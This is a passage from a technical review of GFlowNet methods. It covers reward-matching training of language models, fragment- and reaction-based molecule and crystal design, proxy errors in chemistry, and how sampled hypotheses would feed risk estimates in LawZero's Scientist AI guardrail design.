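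Without clipping, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GFlowRL averaged 37.0%, only 1.4 points above FlowRL, so most of GFlowRL's advantage came from clipping rather than from its new estimate of Z. The comparison also isn't fully controlled. Liu and colleagues probably reused the baseline scores from the FlowRL paper, since the two sets match almost exactly, and they list 16 training responses per prompt, while FlowRL used eight.

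The GFlowRL paper also reports that the plain log-variance loss, on which its estimate builds, reached only 25.3%. This is surprising because the two methods have the same basic gradient on freshly sampled responses. GFlowRL treats the group average as a constant when computing the gradient, but this makes no difference because deviations from an average add up to zero. The gap must come from other parts of the method, such as length normalization, importance weights and clipping.

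At 14 billion parameters, GFlowRL reached a Codeforces rating of 2048, compared with 1904 for FlowRL and 1936 for DeepCoder, which was trained from the same model with a version of GRPO. OpenAI's older o1 and o3-mini models scored 1891 and 2073. With 16 attempts at each of 408 problems, GFlowRL solved 108 that DeepCoder didn't, and DeepCoder solved two that GFlowRL didn't. GFlowRL may cover more ways of solving a problem, but unfinished output may also account for some of the difference, since DeepCoder failed all 16 attempts at one easy problem and the example shown contains no executable code.

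The largest tests used mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. FlowRL failed to converge on both.

| Model | Active parameters | Original | GRPO | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 3 billion | 74.5 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 22 billion | 81.3 | 82.4 | 83.4 |

These are again average accuracies on the six math benchmarks. The 235-billion-parameter run had only 30 training steps, compared with 100 for GRPO. The run shows that the method can train a model of this size, but its one-point gain over GRPO is modest.

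### Images, prompts and hidden states

Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*, applied the subtrajectory method to questions about images, using models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their reasoning chains run to about 1,000 tokens, and scoring the chain after every token would take too much computation, so they computed the reward at every eighth token and interpolated in between. They also discarded sampled chains that scored too far below a reference chain from a stronger model. This stopped the sampler from drifting into meaningless text, but it removed the training signal that would make poor chains rarer.

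The 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.4% on MathVista, a visual math benchmark, and 54.9% on MMMU, which has college-level questions from many subjects. GRPO scored 62.6% and 47.9%. However, the new model also sampled several chains for each question and picked the answer with the highest estimated likelihood. With the same selection method, a model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning scored 64.4% and 51.6%, so the GFlowNet training added three to four points.

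In prompt search, the hypothesis is an instruction and the data are a few labeled examples. In *GFLOWPO*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) began with a posterior over instructions but found that the likelihood of the training answers predicted test accuracy poorly. They replaced the likelihood with the number of correct training answers, which gives a much flatter distribution. If one instruction gets 30 of 32 examples right and another gets 15, the first has only twice the weight. The likelihood would favor the first by a factor of about 200 trillion if both instructions gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on the examples they got right and 0.1 on the rest.

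The prior also changes during the search, because GFLOWPO keeps adding successful instructions to the prompt that defines it. This makes GFLOWPO more a search method than a posterior sampler. Its search worked well, with an average accuracy of 78.7% on six text classification tasks, compared with 76.0% for a GRPO-based method and 75.8% for a PPO-based one.

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, replaced written reasoning with a sequence of continuous vectors inside the model. Their reward is a score for the answer multiplied by a penalty that grows with the number of vectors. It favors correct, short reasoning and is not a prior times a likelihood. They report 9.5% higher accuracy and 27.2% shorter reasoning than strong earlier methods of this kind.

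### Posterior sampling or a way to keep answers diverse

Hu and colleagues' target is a true posterior under the language model. The target in Bartoldson and colleagues' math runs, with a yes-or-no checker and a large k, is also very close to a true posterior. FlowRL and GFlowRL start from the same idea, but their modifications affect the target in different ways.

The reference model brings the target closer to a posterior. FlowRL's first formula makes a response's probability proportional to exp(k × r), so nonsense that ends in the right answer is as probable as a clear solution, and there are far more ways to write nonsense. Multiplying by π_ref restores a sensible prior. The reference model may also account for some of the diversity that the papers attribute to distribution matching. In principle, PPO and GRPO have the same target if they use a matching KL penalty, but the GFlowRL paper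 sets GRPO's penalty to zero.

Group normalization makes the target depend on how well the sampler is performing. A right answer scores two standard deviations higher than a wrong one if half the responses in a group are correct, and three if only one in eight is. This difference hardly matters for yes-or-no rewards, since wrong answers have almost no probability under the target in either case. With a graded reward, such as the share of software tests passed, it changes how much more probability the target gives to better programs.

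Length normalization changes the target even among correct answers. Liu and colleagues show that the exact solution becomes

π(z | x) = π_ref(z | x) × exp(|z| × (k × r(z) − c))

where c is a constant for each prompt. Suppose a problem has only two correct solutions, of 500 and 600 tokens, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5%. In the posterior, each has a probability of 50%. With length normalization, the longer one gets 69% and the shorter one 31%. The bias is greatest when the reference model rarely finds a correct solution. Liu and colleagues accept it as the price of stability and argue that it is mild, because response lengths usually vary little within a group.

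Clipping doesn't change the exact solution, where every flow gap is zero, but it can strongly affect training before then. The paper lists clipping bounds of 0.2 and 0.28. If these apply to the flow gap, then with k = 8 and half the responses correct, the gaps start at about −4 and +4, so all of them are clipped. The update then depends on which responses were correct but not on how far each is from its target probability, much as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

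Accuracy gives a rough idea of how far these samplers remain from the target. With k = 8 and rewards of 1 and 0, samples from the target are correct at least 97% of the time on any problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, and length normalization only raises that percentage. GFlowRL's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41% accuracy on new problems. The reference model may almost never solve some of these problems, but on many others the sampler must be far from the target. This is expected because the target depends on the correct answer, which the sampler doesn't have.

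Few papers directly measure how far a fine-tuned model's distribution is from its target. Hu and colleagues measured this distance for random integers. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated a KL divergence for summaries, but from the reference model, which is the prior, rather than from the target. Liu and colleagues tested methods on an artificial mixture of three Gaussians. After 500 steps, GRPO had collapsed onto one of the Gaussians, FlowRL's samples were nearly uniform, and GFlowRL covered the modes better than either.

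The main evidence for diversity on reasoning tasks comes from another language model, which rated the diversity of sets of solutions from 1 to 5. GFlowRL scored 3.93, FlowRL 2.64, GRPO 1.21 and PPO 1.15. These scores suggest that the newer methods preserve more ways of solving a problem, but they can't show that each appears in proportion to its posterior probability, because a sampler can be more or less varied than the posterior.

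So the large systems are better described as reinforcement learning with a reward-matching loss that keeps answers diverse. This approach can still be useful, since it came with higher accuracy.

Problems with a yes-or-no checker allow a more direct test. We can sample from the reference model and keep the correct responses, which are samples from the posterior given a correct answer. If the reference model solves a problem 23% of the time, this takes about four attempts per sample. A correct sampler would multiply the reference probability of every correct response to the same question by the same factor, so log[π(z | x) / π_ref(z | x)] should be constant across them. An unusually low value would reveal a solution to which the sampler gives too little probability, even if that solution never appears in the sampler's own output.

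Passing this test would not ensure that the samples are reliable explanations, which the Explainer in Scientist AI must produce. A checker that scores only the final answer gives full reward to faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

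## Searching for molecules and materials

Chemists and materials scientists have the longest practical experience with GFlowNets, and the reward in their work is nearly always a stand-in for something slower to measure. Researchers score most candidates with a learned proxy, which takes almost no time to run. They test some of these in physics simulations, such as docking, which fits a molecule into a protein's binding pocket, or density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the behavior of the electrons in a material. Far fewer candidates reach a laboratory, and one that does well at any stage can still fail at the next.

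### The 2021 molecule experiment

Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues built molecules by joining ready-made fragments. At each step, the sampler either stopped or chose an atom on the current molecule and a fragment to attach to it. It had between 100 and 2,000 options, depending on the molecule. The target was soluble epoxide hydrolase (sEH), an enzyme that a drug might block. The reward came from a graph neural network that predicted the scores a docking simulation would give. The team trained the network on 300,000 molecules, with the scores rescaled so that most fell between 0 and 10. Its mean squared error on test molecules was 0.6, or a typical error of about 0.8.

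The main baselines were PPO and MARS, an MCMC method for molecules. In its best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 different molecules with a score above 8. The proxy's dataset had only 233 molecules scoring that high, and the GFlowNet found 39 of them. The GFlowNet's high-scoring molecules had more than 1,500 different scaffolds (the rings of a molecule and the links between them), compared with fewer than 100 for MARS. The average similarity among each method's top 1,000 molecules was 0.44 for the GFlowNet, 0.59 for MARS and 0.62 for PPO, where 1 means that two molecules share all the substructures counted.

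This is good evidence that the sampler found many high-scoring regions of the proxy, but much weaker evidence about binding. Molecules above 8 made up less than 0.1% of the proxy's data, so the typical error of 0.8 mostly describes ordinary molecules, and about 2,300 of the GFlowNet's best finds were not in that data. The team said it was not trying to solve drug design, which would also have to consider toxicity and whether the molecules could be made. The comparison with PPO is also out of date, since the entropic version of PPO from 2026 beat the standard GFlowNet losses on a similar protein-binding task.

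### Testing in rounds

Active learning uses a slower but more reliable score, called the oracle, to correct the proxy as the search proceeds:

1. Train the proxy on all the molecules measured so far.
2. Train the GFlowNet with the proxy as its reward.
3. Sample a batch of molecules and measure them with the oracle.
4. Add the results to the data and go back to step 1.

The 2021 version used the docking program AutoDock as the oracle, starting with 2,000 docked molecules and adding 200 per round. The GFlowNet's best molecules docked better than those from MARS or from random selection, while PPO's training was too unstable to report. Average similarity went from 0.60 in the starting set to 0.54 for the GFlowNet and 0.64 for MARS by the last round. This result is stronger than the first one because the simulation itself scored the molecules. Moksh Jain and colleagues applied the same loop to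 biological sequences in 2022.

The reward in step 2 can include the proxy's uncertainty as well as its prediction, an idea from Bayesian optimization. Suppose the proxy predicts 6 ± 0.5 for one molecule and 5 ± 2 for another. If the reward is the prediction plus the uncertainty, the molecules get 6.5 and 7, so the second one now comes up more often. Testing it will either reveal a good molecule or correct a large error in the proxy's prediction.

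A GFlowNet can also search purely for informative tests. *Why Pool When You Can Flow?* (2025) presents BALD-GFlowNet, which generates molecules for active learning instead of ranking every molecule in a large pool. BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, measures how much a test result should reduce uncertainty about the proxy. If two equally plausible versions of the proxy give a molecule a 90% and a 10% chance of being active, testing it yields about 0.53 bits of information about which version is right. If both give 50%, the result is just as hard to predict, but the test yields no information about which version is right. The samples therefore reflect the value of testing each molecule rather than a posterior over good molecules.

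### Several goals at once

A useful drug has to bind to its target, dissolve in water and do little harm elsewhere. The simplest approach is to combine the scores for these goals into one reward, but the formula affects how often each molecule is sampled. Suppose molecule A scores 0.9 for binding and 0.1 for solubility, while B scores 0.6 for both. B is 1.2 times as likely to be sampled as A if the reward is the average of the two scores, and four times as likely if it is their product, because a very low score on one goal makes the product low even when the other score is high.

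The right balance is seldom known in advance. In *SyntheMol-RL*, Swanson, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to design antibiotics. They found that the best weights for antibacterial activity and solubility differed between two versions of their model, and that results were sensitive to the choice. Their program therefore adjusts the weights during the search. For a GFlowNet, changing the weights changes the target, so the network has to keep adjusting. Alternatively, the network can take the weights as an input, as with the sharpening power β, so that chemists can choose different trade-offs after training.

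### Molecules that nobody can make

When a program builds a molecule from fragments, attaching a ring to a particular atom takes one step in the construction graph, but in a laboratory it may take a dozen reactions or be impossible. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors* that many molecules with high predicted scores are unstable or impossible to make. They count a molecule as synthesizable if a search program can find a synthesis route to it.

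Reaction-based samplers solve this by changing the construction graph. The sampler starts with a purchasable molecule. At each step it either stops or applies a known reaction to the current molecule, sometimes adding a second purchasable molecule. The trajectory therefore lists the steps for synthesizing the final molecule.

The difficulty is the number of options. With 105 reactions and 200,000 purchasable parts, a single step has 21 million combinations before ruling out parts that don't fit the reaction. Three samplers from 2024 handle libraries of very different sizes: *RGFN* (Koziarski, Rekesh and colleagues, 2024), *SynFlowNet* (2024), and RxnFlow, introduced in *Generative Flows on Synthetic Pathway for Drug Design* (2024).

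| Sampler | Purchasable parts | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| RGFN | 350 in the main experiments, up to 64,000 in scaling tests | Up to 4 per molecule |
| SynFlowNet | 10,000 in the main experiments, up to 200,000 in scaling tests | 105 types |
| RxnFlow | 1.2 million | 71 types, up to 3 per molecule |

RxnFlow considers only a sample of the parts in its library at each step, which keeps the computation close to what 10,000 parts would require. It can also use new parts without retraining.

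RGFN's rewards were roughly comparable to those of other methods, and its molecules were easier to make than a fragment-based GFlowNet's. SynFlowNet found more varied molecules than reinforcement learning did. RxnFlow reports better results than earlier reaction-based and fragment-based models when designing molecules for particular protein pockets. These comparisons all use computed scores. Researchers at Simon Fraser University have since built CGFlow, which also tracks the positions of the atoms in space as it assembles a molecule, according to SFU (2025).

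Building molecules from reactions also creates a new source of bias. Undoing a reaction can leave a piece that no supplier sells and no listed reaction can produce, so the backward path can never reach a starting material. Suppose a molecule has two possible last reactions, and undoing one of them leads to such a dead end. A uniform backward policy gives each reaction a probability of 1/2, so the only route the sampler can use gets 1/2 instead of 1. Trajectory balance then matches Z × P_F(τ) to half of the reward, and the sampler produces the molecule half as often as it should. RxnFlow and a later version of SynFlowNet handle these dead ends, which RGFN and the first version of SynFlowNet did not. The later SynFlowNet does so by training the backward policy with its own objective.

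The choice of parts and reactions also works like a prior, because it rules some molecules out and makes others easy to reach. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this deliberately in *Designing the Haystack*. In one of their spaces, they combine substances from human metabolism through reactions that enzymes carry out, hoping the products will suit the body. Compared with molecules built from ordinary commercial parts, a larger share of these products met the desired thresholds on 28 of 35 predicted properties, mostly related to absorption, metabolism and toxicity. They did worse on predicted ability to pass through cell layers.

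The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is partly circular. Zhu and colleagues use toxicity predictors to show that their molecules are safer, but they also argue that such predictors are unreliable because the data are scarce, with fewer than a thousand measurements for many properties and very few examples of rare, serious side effects.

### Learning what can be made

A fixed list of reactions is also a limitation, since it excludes every molecule that needs a reaction outside the list. Kim and colleagues let their sampler, S3-GFN, write any molecule as a string of text and teach it to avoid those that can't be made. They start from a language model that has already learned from large collections of molecules, almost all of them synthesizable. The target is

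p(x) ∝ R(x) × p_prior(x) if the search program finds a route to x, and 0 otherwise

This has the form of a posterior, with the language model as the prior, as in the work on sampling explanations.

Training only on synthesizable molecules would not stop the sampler from generating ones that can't be made, because the loss is computed only on the trajectories in the training data. If half of the sampler's output is impossible to make and the learned Z is twice its correct value, the loss can still be zero on every synthesizable molecule.

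S3-GFN therefore keeps a second replay buffer of molecules that failed the check, and adds a loss that compares them with molecules that passed. For one passing molecule with probability p₊ and one failing molecule with probability p₋, the loss is −log[p₊/(p₊ + p₋)]. It is 0.69 when the two are equally likely and 0.01 when the failing one is 100 times less likely. The exact target gives failing molecules zero probability, which makes this loss zero, so in principle it doesn't distort the proportions among the passing ones.

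Kim and colleagues report that more than 95% of S3-GFN's molecules passed the check and that S3-GFN earned higher rewards than reaction-based GFlowNets. S3-GFN needs only a little more training when the definition of "synthesizable" changes. But the search program that supplied the training labels just approximates what a chemist can make.

### Crystals

A crystal repeats one small box of atoms, the unit cell, in every direction. In 2023, a team led by Mila researchers introduced Crystal-GFN, which builds a crystal in stages. According to *LeMat-GenBench* (2025), it first chooses a space group (the crystal's pattern of symmetries), then the elements and their proportions, and finally the lengths and angles of the cell. A mask blocks impossible choices, much as the causal-graph sampler blocks loops. *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025) describes one of the rules, which is that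 the electric charges must balance.

Its rewards have favored low formation energy (a sign of stability), high density or a chosen band gap, which determines how well a material conducts electricity. *Artificial Intelligence and Generative Models for Materials Discovery* (2025), a review, reports that DFT simulations validated the crystals, which is stronger evidence than a proxy alone provides.

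The three stages don't specify the position of each atom, which a DFT calculation requires. SHAFT, from *Efficient Symmetry-Aware Materials Generation via Hierarchical Generative Flow Networks* (2024), adds the atoms as a last stage and uses symmetry to save steps. For example, table salt has eight atoms in its standard unit cell, four sodium and four chlorine. Once the sampler has chosen the space group, it only has to place one atom of each element, because the symmetries fix the other six. According to the 2025 review of crystalline materials, SHAFT generates more valid, diverse and stable structures than either a GFlowNet without this hierarchy or a diffusion-based generative model.

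Later systems target particular uses, but their computed rewards can be far from the real goal. MatGFN designs porous materials to capture carbon dioxide, but its reward is surface area per gram. A large surface helps, though it doesn't ensure that carbon dioxide will stick. *Catalyst GFlowNet for electrocatalyst design* (2025) searches for materials that help produce hydrogen from water and replaces DFT with a learned proxy to save time. It mentions laboratory testing only as a possible next step.

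We can check a sampler's coverage directly if the family of crystals is small enough. *GFlowState* (2026), which presents a tool for visualizing GFlowNet training, restricted the crystal task to two cubic space groups. A validation set could then span the whole space, and researchers could compare the sampler's output with it.

### When reward evaluations are limited

The 2021 experiment allowed each method up to a million molecules, which is practical when a proxy scores them but not when a slow simulation does. *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025) compared a rival method with RGFN, SynFlowNet and RxnFlow. It concludes that GFlowNets produce diverse molecules but can need more reward evaluations to find good ones. It adds that PMO, a benchmark that gives every method the same evaluation budget, had already shown this. The GFlowNet studies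 it discusses evaluated between 100,000 and 300,000 molecules. At one minute per evaluation, that would take a single machine between 69 and 208 days.

The developers of the competing method have an interest in this conclusion, but it makes sense. A GFlowNet is designed to sample molecules in proportion to their reward, so it also produces mediocre ones, and evaluating those is wasted effort when the goal is to find the best. Sharpening the reward reduces this waste but also some of the diversity. In the competing method's tests, the setting that most strongly favored known good molecules was also the most efficient.

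GFlowNets can learn off-policy, so they can train on molecules found by genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine the best molecules so far. Kim and colleagues added molecules from a genetic search to S3-GFN's replay buffer and report that this gave the strongest results on benchmarks that allow few evaluations. Because those results came from combining the two methods, a team that can run only a few thousand simulations should probably not rely on a GFlowNet alone.

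GFlowNets can do very well when the goal is to find many different candidates. Swanson and colleagues compared four generators on predicted activity against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections. They counted the molecules that passed filters for activity, solubility, novelty and diversity.

| Method | Molecules generated | Passed all filters |
|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 10,304 | 1,152 |
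| SyntheMol-RL, simpler value network | 9,228 | 205 |
| SyntheMol-RL, graph network | 10,983 | 186 |
| REINVENT 4 | 9,840 | 36 |

REINVENT 4 is a widely used reinforcement learning system for designing molecules. The GFlowNet won by a factor of more than five in a comparison run by the makers of a different method, who had no reason to favor the GFlowNet. SyntheMol-RL had the harder task because it could only choose from about 46 billion molecules that the suppliers Enamine and WuXi offer to make to order.

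### In the laboratory

In the same study, Swanson and colleagues asked chemists at the two suppliers about making the molecules, a step that most of this literature leaves out. The suppliers offered only limited synthesis for those from the GFlowNet and REINVENT 4, at up to 62 times the cost of SyntheMol-RL's molecules and with waits up to 5.7 times as long. The GFlowNet had by far the most predicted hits, but the team tested none of its molecules, so we don't know whether they would have killed bacteria.

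The compounds tested in the laboratory came from SyntheMol-RL and three baselines. In the table, a compound counts as potent if 8 micrograms per milliliter or less completely stopped the bacteria from growing.

| Source of the compounds | Tested | Potent |
|---|---|---|
| SyntheMol-RL, graph network | 38 | 11 |
| SyntheMol-RL, simpler value network | 41 | 2 |
| Older SyntheMol, using tree search | 38 | 0 |
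| Screening 21 million molecules one by one | 37 | 2 |
| Random choice from the suppliers' molecules | 44 | 0 |

Seven of SyntheMol-RL's 13 potent compounds were also structurally new. One of them, synthecin, stopped the growth of drug-resistant *S. aureus* in infected wounds in mice.

SyntheMol-RL resembles the reaction-based GFlowNets, although it isn't one itself. It assembles purchasable parts with known reactions and picks each part with a probability that depends on the predicted value of the molecules it could lead to. Its success therefore indirectly supports RGFN and its relatives. It doesn't show whether sampling in exact proportion to reward is useful, because SyntheMol-RL isn't designed to sample that way.

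The results also show that molecules classed as synthesizable often cannot be obtained. SyntheMol-RL and its baselines used the suppliers' own building blocks and reactions, yet Enamine had only 66% of the requested compounds available for synthesis and made 79% of those ordered. Together these figures suggest that about half of such proposals would reach a test. Losses should be similar for a reaction-based GFlowNet, even if all its molecules are classed as synthesizable on a computer.

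There is much less laboratory evidence than computational evidence for molecules designed by GFlowNets. Kim and colleagues complain that evaluations in this area often stop at computational benchmarks. SynFlowNet used experimental data from screens that show which small fragments bind to a protein, but these data guided the design and did not test the finished molecules. The method's hit rate in drug discovery will remain unknown until studies report how many GFlowNet molecules chemists made and how many worked.

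### Exploiting the proxy's mistakes

The GFlowNet in the antibiotics study was trained to make molecules that were easy to synthesize. Its reward included the SAScore, a standard formula that uses a molecule's complexity and fragments to estimate how hard it is to make, and all 1,152 hits had passed a threshold on that score. The suppliers' chemists disagreed with the formula, so the error was in the reward rather than in the sampler.

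A proxy can be accurate on almost every molecule and still mislead a search. Suppose one molecule in a million binds well and the proxy gives it a high score, but the proxy also gives the same score to one in 10,000 of the molecules that don't bind well. The proxy is then right 99.99% of the time and would make about one mistake on a test set of 10,000 random molecules. But there are about 100 false hits for every true one, so only about 1% of the top-scoring molecules bind well. Using a better sampler or sharpening the reward wouldn't help, because the true and false hits have the same score.

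The proxy can also be less accurate on the molecules the search finds than its test error suggests. The search favors molecules that the proxy scores higher than nearly everything in its training data, and the proxy had the fewest training examples in that range.

Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues argue that diversity is particularly important when the oracle is uncertain. This is right if the proxy's mistakes are unrelated. Suppose the proxy gives equally high scores to ten families of molecules, each family has a 50% chance of being a false lead, and the laboratory can test 200 molecules. If all 200 come from one family, the chance that all of them fail is 50%. If 20 come from each family and the mistakes are independent, that chance falls to about 1 in 1,000. Diversity makes a very bad batch less likely, but the expected number of good molecules is the same in both cases.

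I would not count on diversity to protect against an error that affects the whole reward. If all ten families score well because of the same flaw, such as a proxy that overrates large molecules, the chance that they all fail goes back to 50%, however varied the batch looks. The SAScore result seems to be an example, since the GFlowNet's hits had passed a filter that removed close relatives and the suppliers still offered only limited synthesis.

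Choosing a batch with several differently built proxies, or checking a few molecules with a slower method before ordering the rest, protects better against that kind of error.

Active learning makes some of these mistakes useful. When the proxy overrates a molecule, the sampler proposes it, the oracle gives it a low score, and the next proxy is trained on that score. Underestimates are harder to correct, because a molecule that the sampler never proposes is never tested. Sharpening the reward also magnifies these errors. With the reward raised to the fourth power, as in one of the 2021 experiments, a molecule that the proxy scores at 1 instead of 8 is sampled 4,096 times too rarely. A laboratory that sharpens the reward should therefore reserve part of each batch for molecules about which the proxy is uncertain, including some with low scores.

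## Using sampled hypotheses to make predictions in Scientist AI

A laboratory can test a sampled molecule before anyone relies on it, but a guardrail, which blocks actions that seem too dangerous, has to estimate an action's risk before the action is taken, often while several explanations of the data are still plausible. The estimate should therefore average the risk over those explanations, weighting each by its posterior probability.

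### Averaging a risk over hypotheses

Suppose the three hypotheses in the worked example imply different probabilities that an action will cause harm:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1/6 | 0.90 | 0.150 |
| {b} | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| {a,b} | 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

The average is about 0.217. Most of it comes from {a}, although {a} is the least probable hypothesis. Using only the most probable hypothesis, {a,b}, would give a risk of 0.10. The collapsed sampler, which never produces {a}, would give about 0.071. If the guardrail blocks any action with a risk above 0.10, it blocks this one only when it uses the full average.

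A perfect sampler can lead to the same mistake if we take too few draws. Ten draws miss {a} with probability (5/6)^10, or about 16%, and the estimate is then at most 0.10. With 100 draws, the standard error is 0.03 and the chance of missing {a} is negligible. Suppose a rarer hypothesis has a posterior probability of 1% and implies certain harm. Ten draws miss it 90% of the time, and we need about 300 for a 95% chance of drawing it at least once. Extra draws don't help the collapsed sampler, since they only bring its estimate closer to 0.071.

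### The 2025 design

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divided Scientist AI into two parts. A world model samples causal theories that explain the observations, and an inference machine, which is a neural network, estimates the probability of an answer to a question. They work together like this:

1. The world model learns to sample theories in proportion to their posterior probability.
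2. The sampled theories generate synthetic examples.
3. The inference machine trains on these examples, possibly along with real data.
4. When a question arrives, the inference machine can answer it without sampling the theories again.

The averaging therefore happens during training. If the world model samples {a}, {b} and {a,b} correctly, harm follows the action in 21.7% of the synthetic examples, and a well-trained inference machine learns to output that figure. If the world model never samples {a}, the figure is 7.1%, and more queries to the inference machine will not correct it.

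Scientist AI separates its world model from its inference machine because describing how the world works can be much simpler than answering questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. A good theory can also generate as many training examples as computing power allows, so the inference machine should need less real data.

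The proposal suggests GFlowNets as one way to sample the theories and cites the causal-graph samplers of Deleu and colleagues as early examples. It cautions that researchers had tried these methods only on domain-specific theories with descriptions short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier AI model to generate. How to scale them further remained an open question.

### The Explainer

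LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, has since changed the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built around a Predictor, which estimates the posterior probability that one statement is true given others. The Predictor can answer a question directly or with help from an Explainer, a "learned amortized proposal model" that suggests a few relevant statements whose truth nobody has observed. The Predictor estimates the probabilities of these statements.

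In the worked example, the procedure could go as follows:

1. The Explainer proposes two statements, "a matters" and "b matters".
2. The Predictor gives the first a probability of 2/3, and a random draw with that probability makes it true.
3. The Predictor gives the second a probability of 3/4 if the first is true, and this time the draw makes it false.
4. The Predictor estimates the probability of harm if a matters and b doesn't, which is 0.9.
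5. The system repeats this, perhaps with other sets of statements, and averages the answers.

With exact probabilities, the average approaches 0.217. Two statements have only four combinations of truth values, so the system could instead sum over all four and avoid the 16% chance of missing {a}. Sampling becomes necessary with twenty statements, which have more than a million combinations.

In the 2025 version, a theory's weight in the average depends on how often the world model produces it. In the 2026 version, the Predictor sets the weight, so "b matters" doesn't become more probable if the Explainer proposes it every time. If the Predictor's probabilities are accurate, the Explainer doesn't have to match the posterior, even though GFlowNets are trained to do so. But it does have to propose the statements that affect the answer, even improbable ones. For example, "b doesn't matter" has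 a probability of only 1/6 but accounts for 69% of the risk.

The Explainer also helps train the Predictor. Most of the training data record what people said, which may be false. For a record of someone claiming x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its proposals. The Predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true, and it can learn from how well that estimate helps explain the record.

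The 2026 requirements call only for a training objective that is zero when every answer equals the posterior probability and positive otherwise. They don't prescribe a GFlowNet loss, but a GFlowNet is still a natural candidate for the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues compare the Explainer's proposals to chains of thought and cite Hu and colleagues' work on sampling chains of thought from a language model. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues had already suggested using a GFlowNet objective to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of an answer.

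### Hypotheses in open-ended language

A causal-graph sampler chooses from a fixed list of possible arrows, and even then its accuracy is well established only on small graphs. An Explainer has no such list, and the right explanation may involve a cause no one thought to measure or combine ideas that never appeared together in the training data.

LawZero is optimistic because the same language can describe both observed and unobserved properties of the world. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that this lets a system generalize to properties it has never observed. Existing language models make this plausible. But understanding a given statement is easier than coming up with it, and an Explainer has to do both.

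The 2026 paper also considers the objection that, outside mathematics and science, a Predictor would rarely see verified facts and so might not learn to judge them. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's "x is true" statements provide that practice. They also expect facts to explain the data more compactly than separate accounts of what each person said. For example, if a compound has some property, that one fact can explain reports from many laboratories. They present this as a premise that needs testing. The premise seems weakest where many people repeat the same mistake, since one popular error can also explain many reports.

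### A usable prior and likelihood

A theory written in words has no scoring formula like those for causal graphs. The 2025 proposal uses a prior that halves with every extra bit in a theory's description, so ten extra bits make the theory 1,024 times less probable before we consider any data. The number of bits depends on the language used to describe the theory, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose it is an important question. If a different language lengthened the description of {a} by ten bits and left the others unchanged, the average risk in the example would fall from 0.217 to 0.080 on the same evidence.

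The likelihood is also hard to compute, because a theory usually describes only part of the world, and calculating how well it predicts the data means averaging over everything it leaves out. The 2025 plan would let the inference machine approximate this calculation, so the sampler's reward would depend on a network that makes its own errors. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to favor theories that are easy to calculate with, much as chemists use chemical rules instead of solving quantum equations for large molecules. This preference is often sensible, but it could also count against a correct theory whose dangerous consequences are hard to work out.

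Language models can now do much of the necessary arithmetic. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they updated their beliefs without reasoning, but that modern reasoning models calculated posteriors exactly when an exact solution existed. With code execution, the reasoning models also closely approximated some posteriors that had no exact solution.

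The study used two kinds of task. In a game of 20 Questions, the hypotheses were all existing animals, but each observation was only a yes or a no. In a simulated laboratory, observations could be complicated, but the model chose from a fixed list of protein classes. A general Scientist AI would have to handle an open list of hypotheses and a difficult likelihood at the same time.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a task closer to the Predictor's job. Seven models estimated the probability of an event directly. In separate conversations, they estimated the probability of each hidden explanation, and of the event given each one. The explanations included whether a source was careful and which of three faults a machine had. If a model's probabilities are consistent, its direct estimate equals the average of its estimates given each explanation, weighted by how probable it considers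 each explanation.

The table shows the results for five of the models, in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap between the two answers | Average error of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
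| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The best models are already quite consistent without the kind of consistency training LawZero proposes. Consistent predictions can still be inaccurate, however, and GPT-6.1 Sol's error was about four times its consistency gap, probably in part because some questions described the evidence only with words such as "usually".

Averaging over explanations didn't always help either. When the average and the direct answer were far apart, the average was more accurate for Gemini, with an error of 1.25 compared with 1.68 for the direct answer. It was less accurate for Haiku (1.41 compared with 0.89) and for DeepSeek. An Explainer can therefore make predictions less accurate if the Predictor judges explanations badly. LawZero's training objective is meant to remove such inconsistencies, so these results are better evidence about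 the starting point than about a finished Scientist AI.

Potash also found that, in every model, answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors. A guardrail could use the gap as a warning sign, since measuring it doesn't require knowing the truth. However, Potash supplied the explanations, so the test doesn't show whether a model would have generated them itself.

### Explanations that the Explainer leaves out

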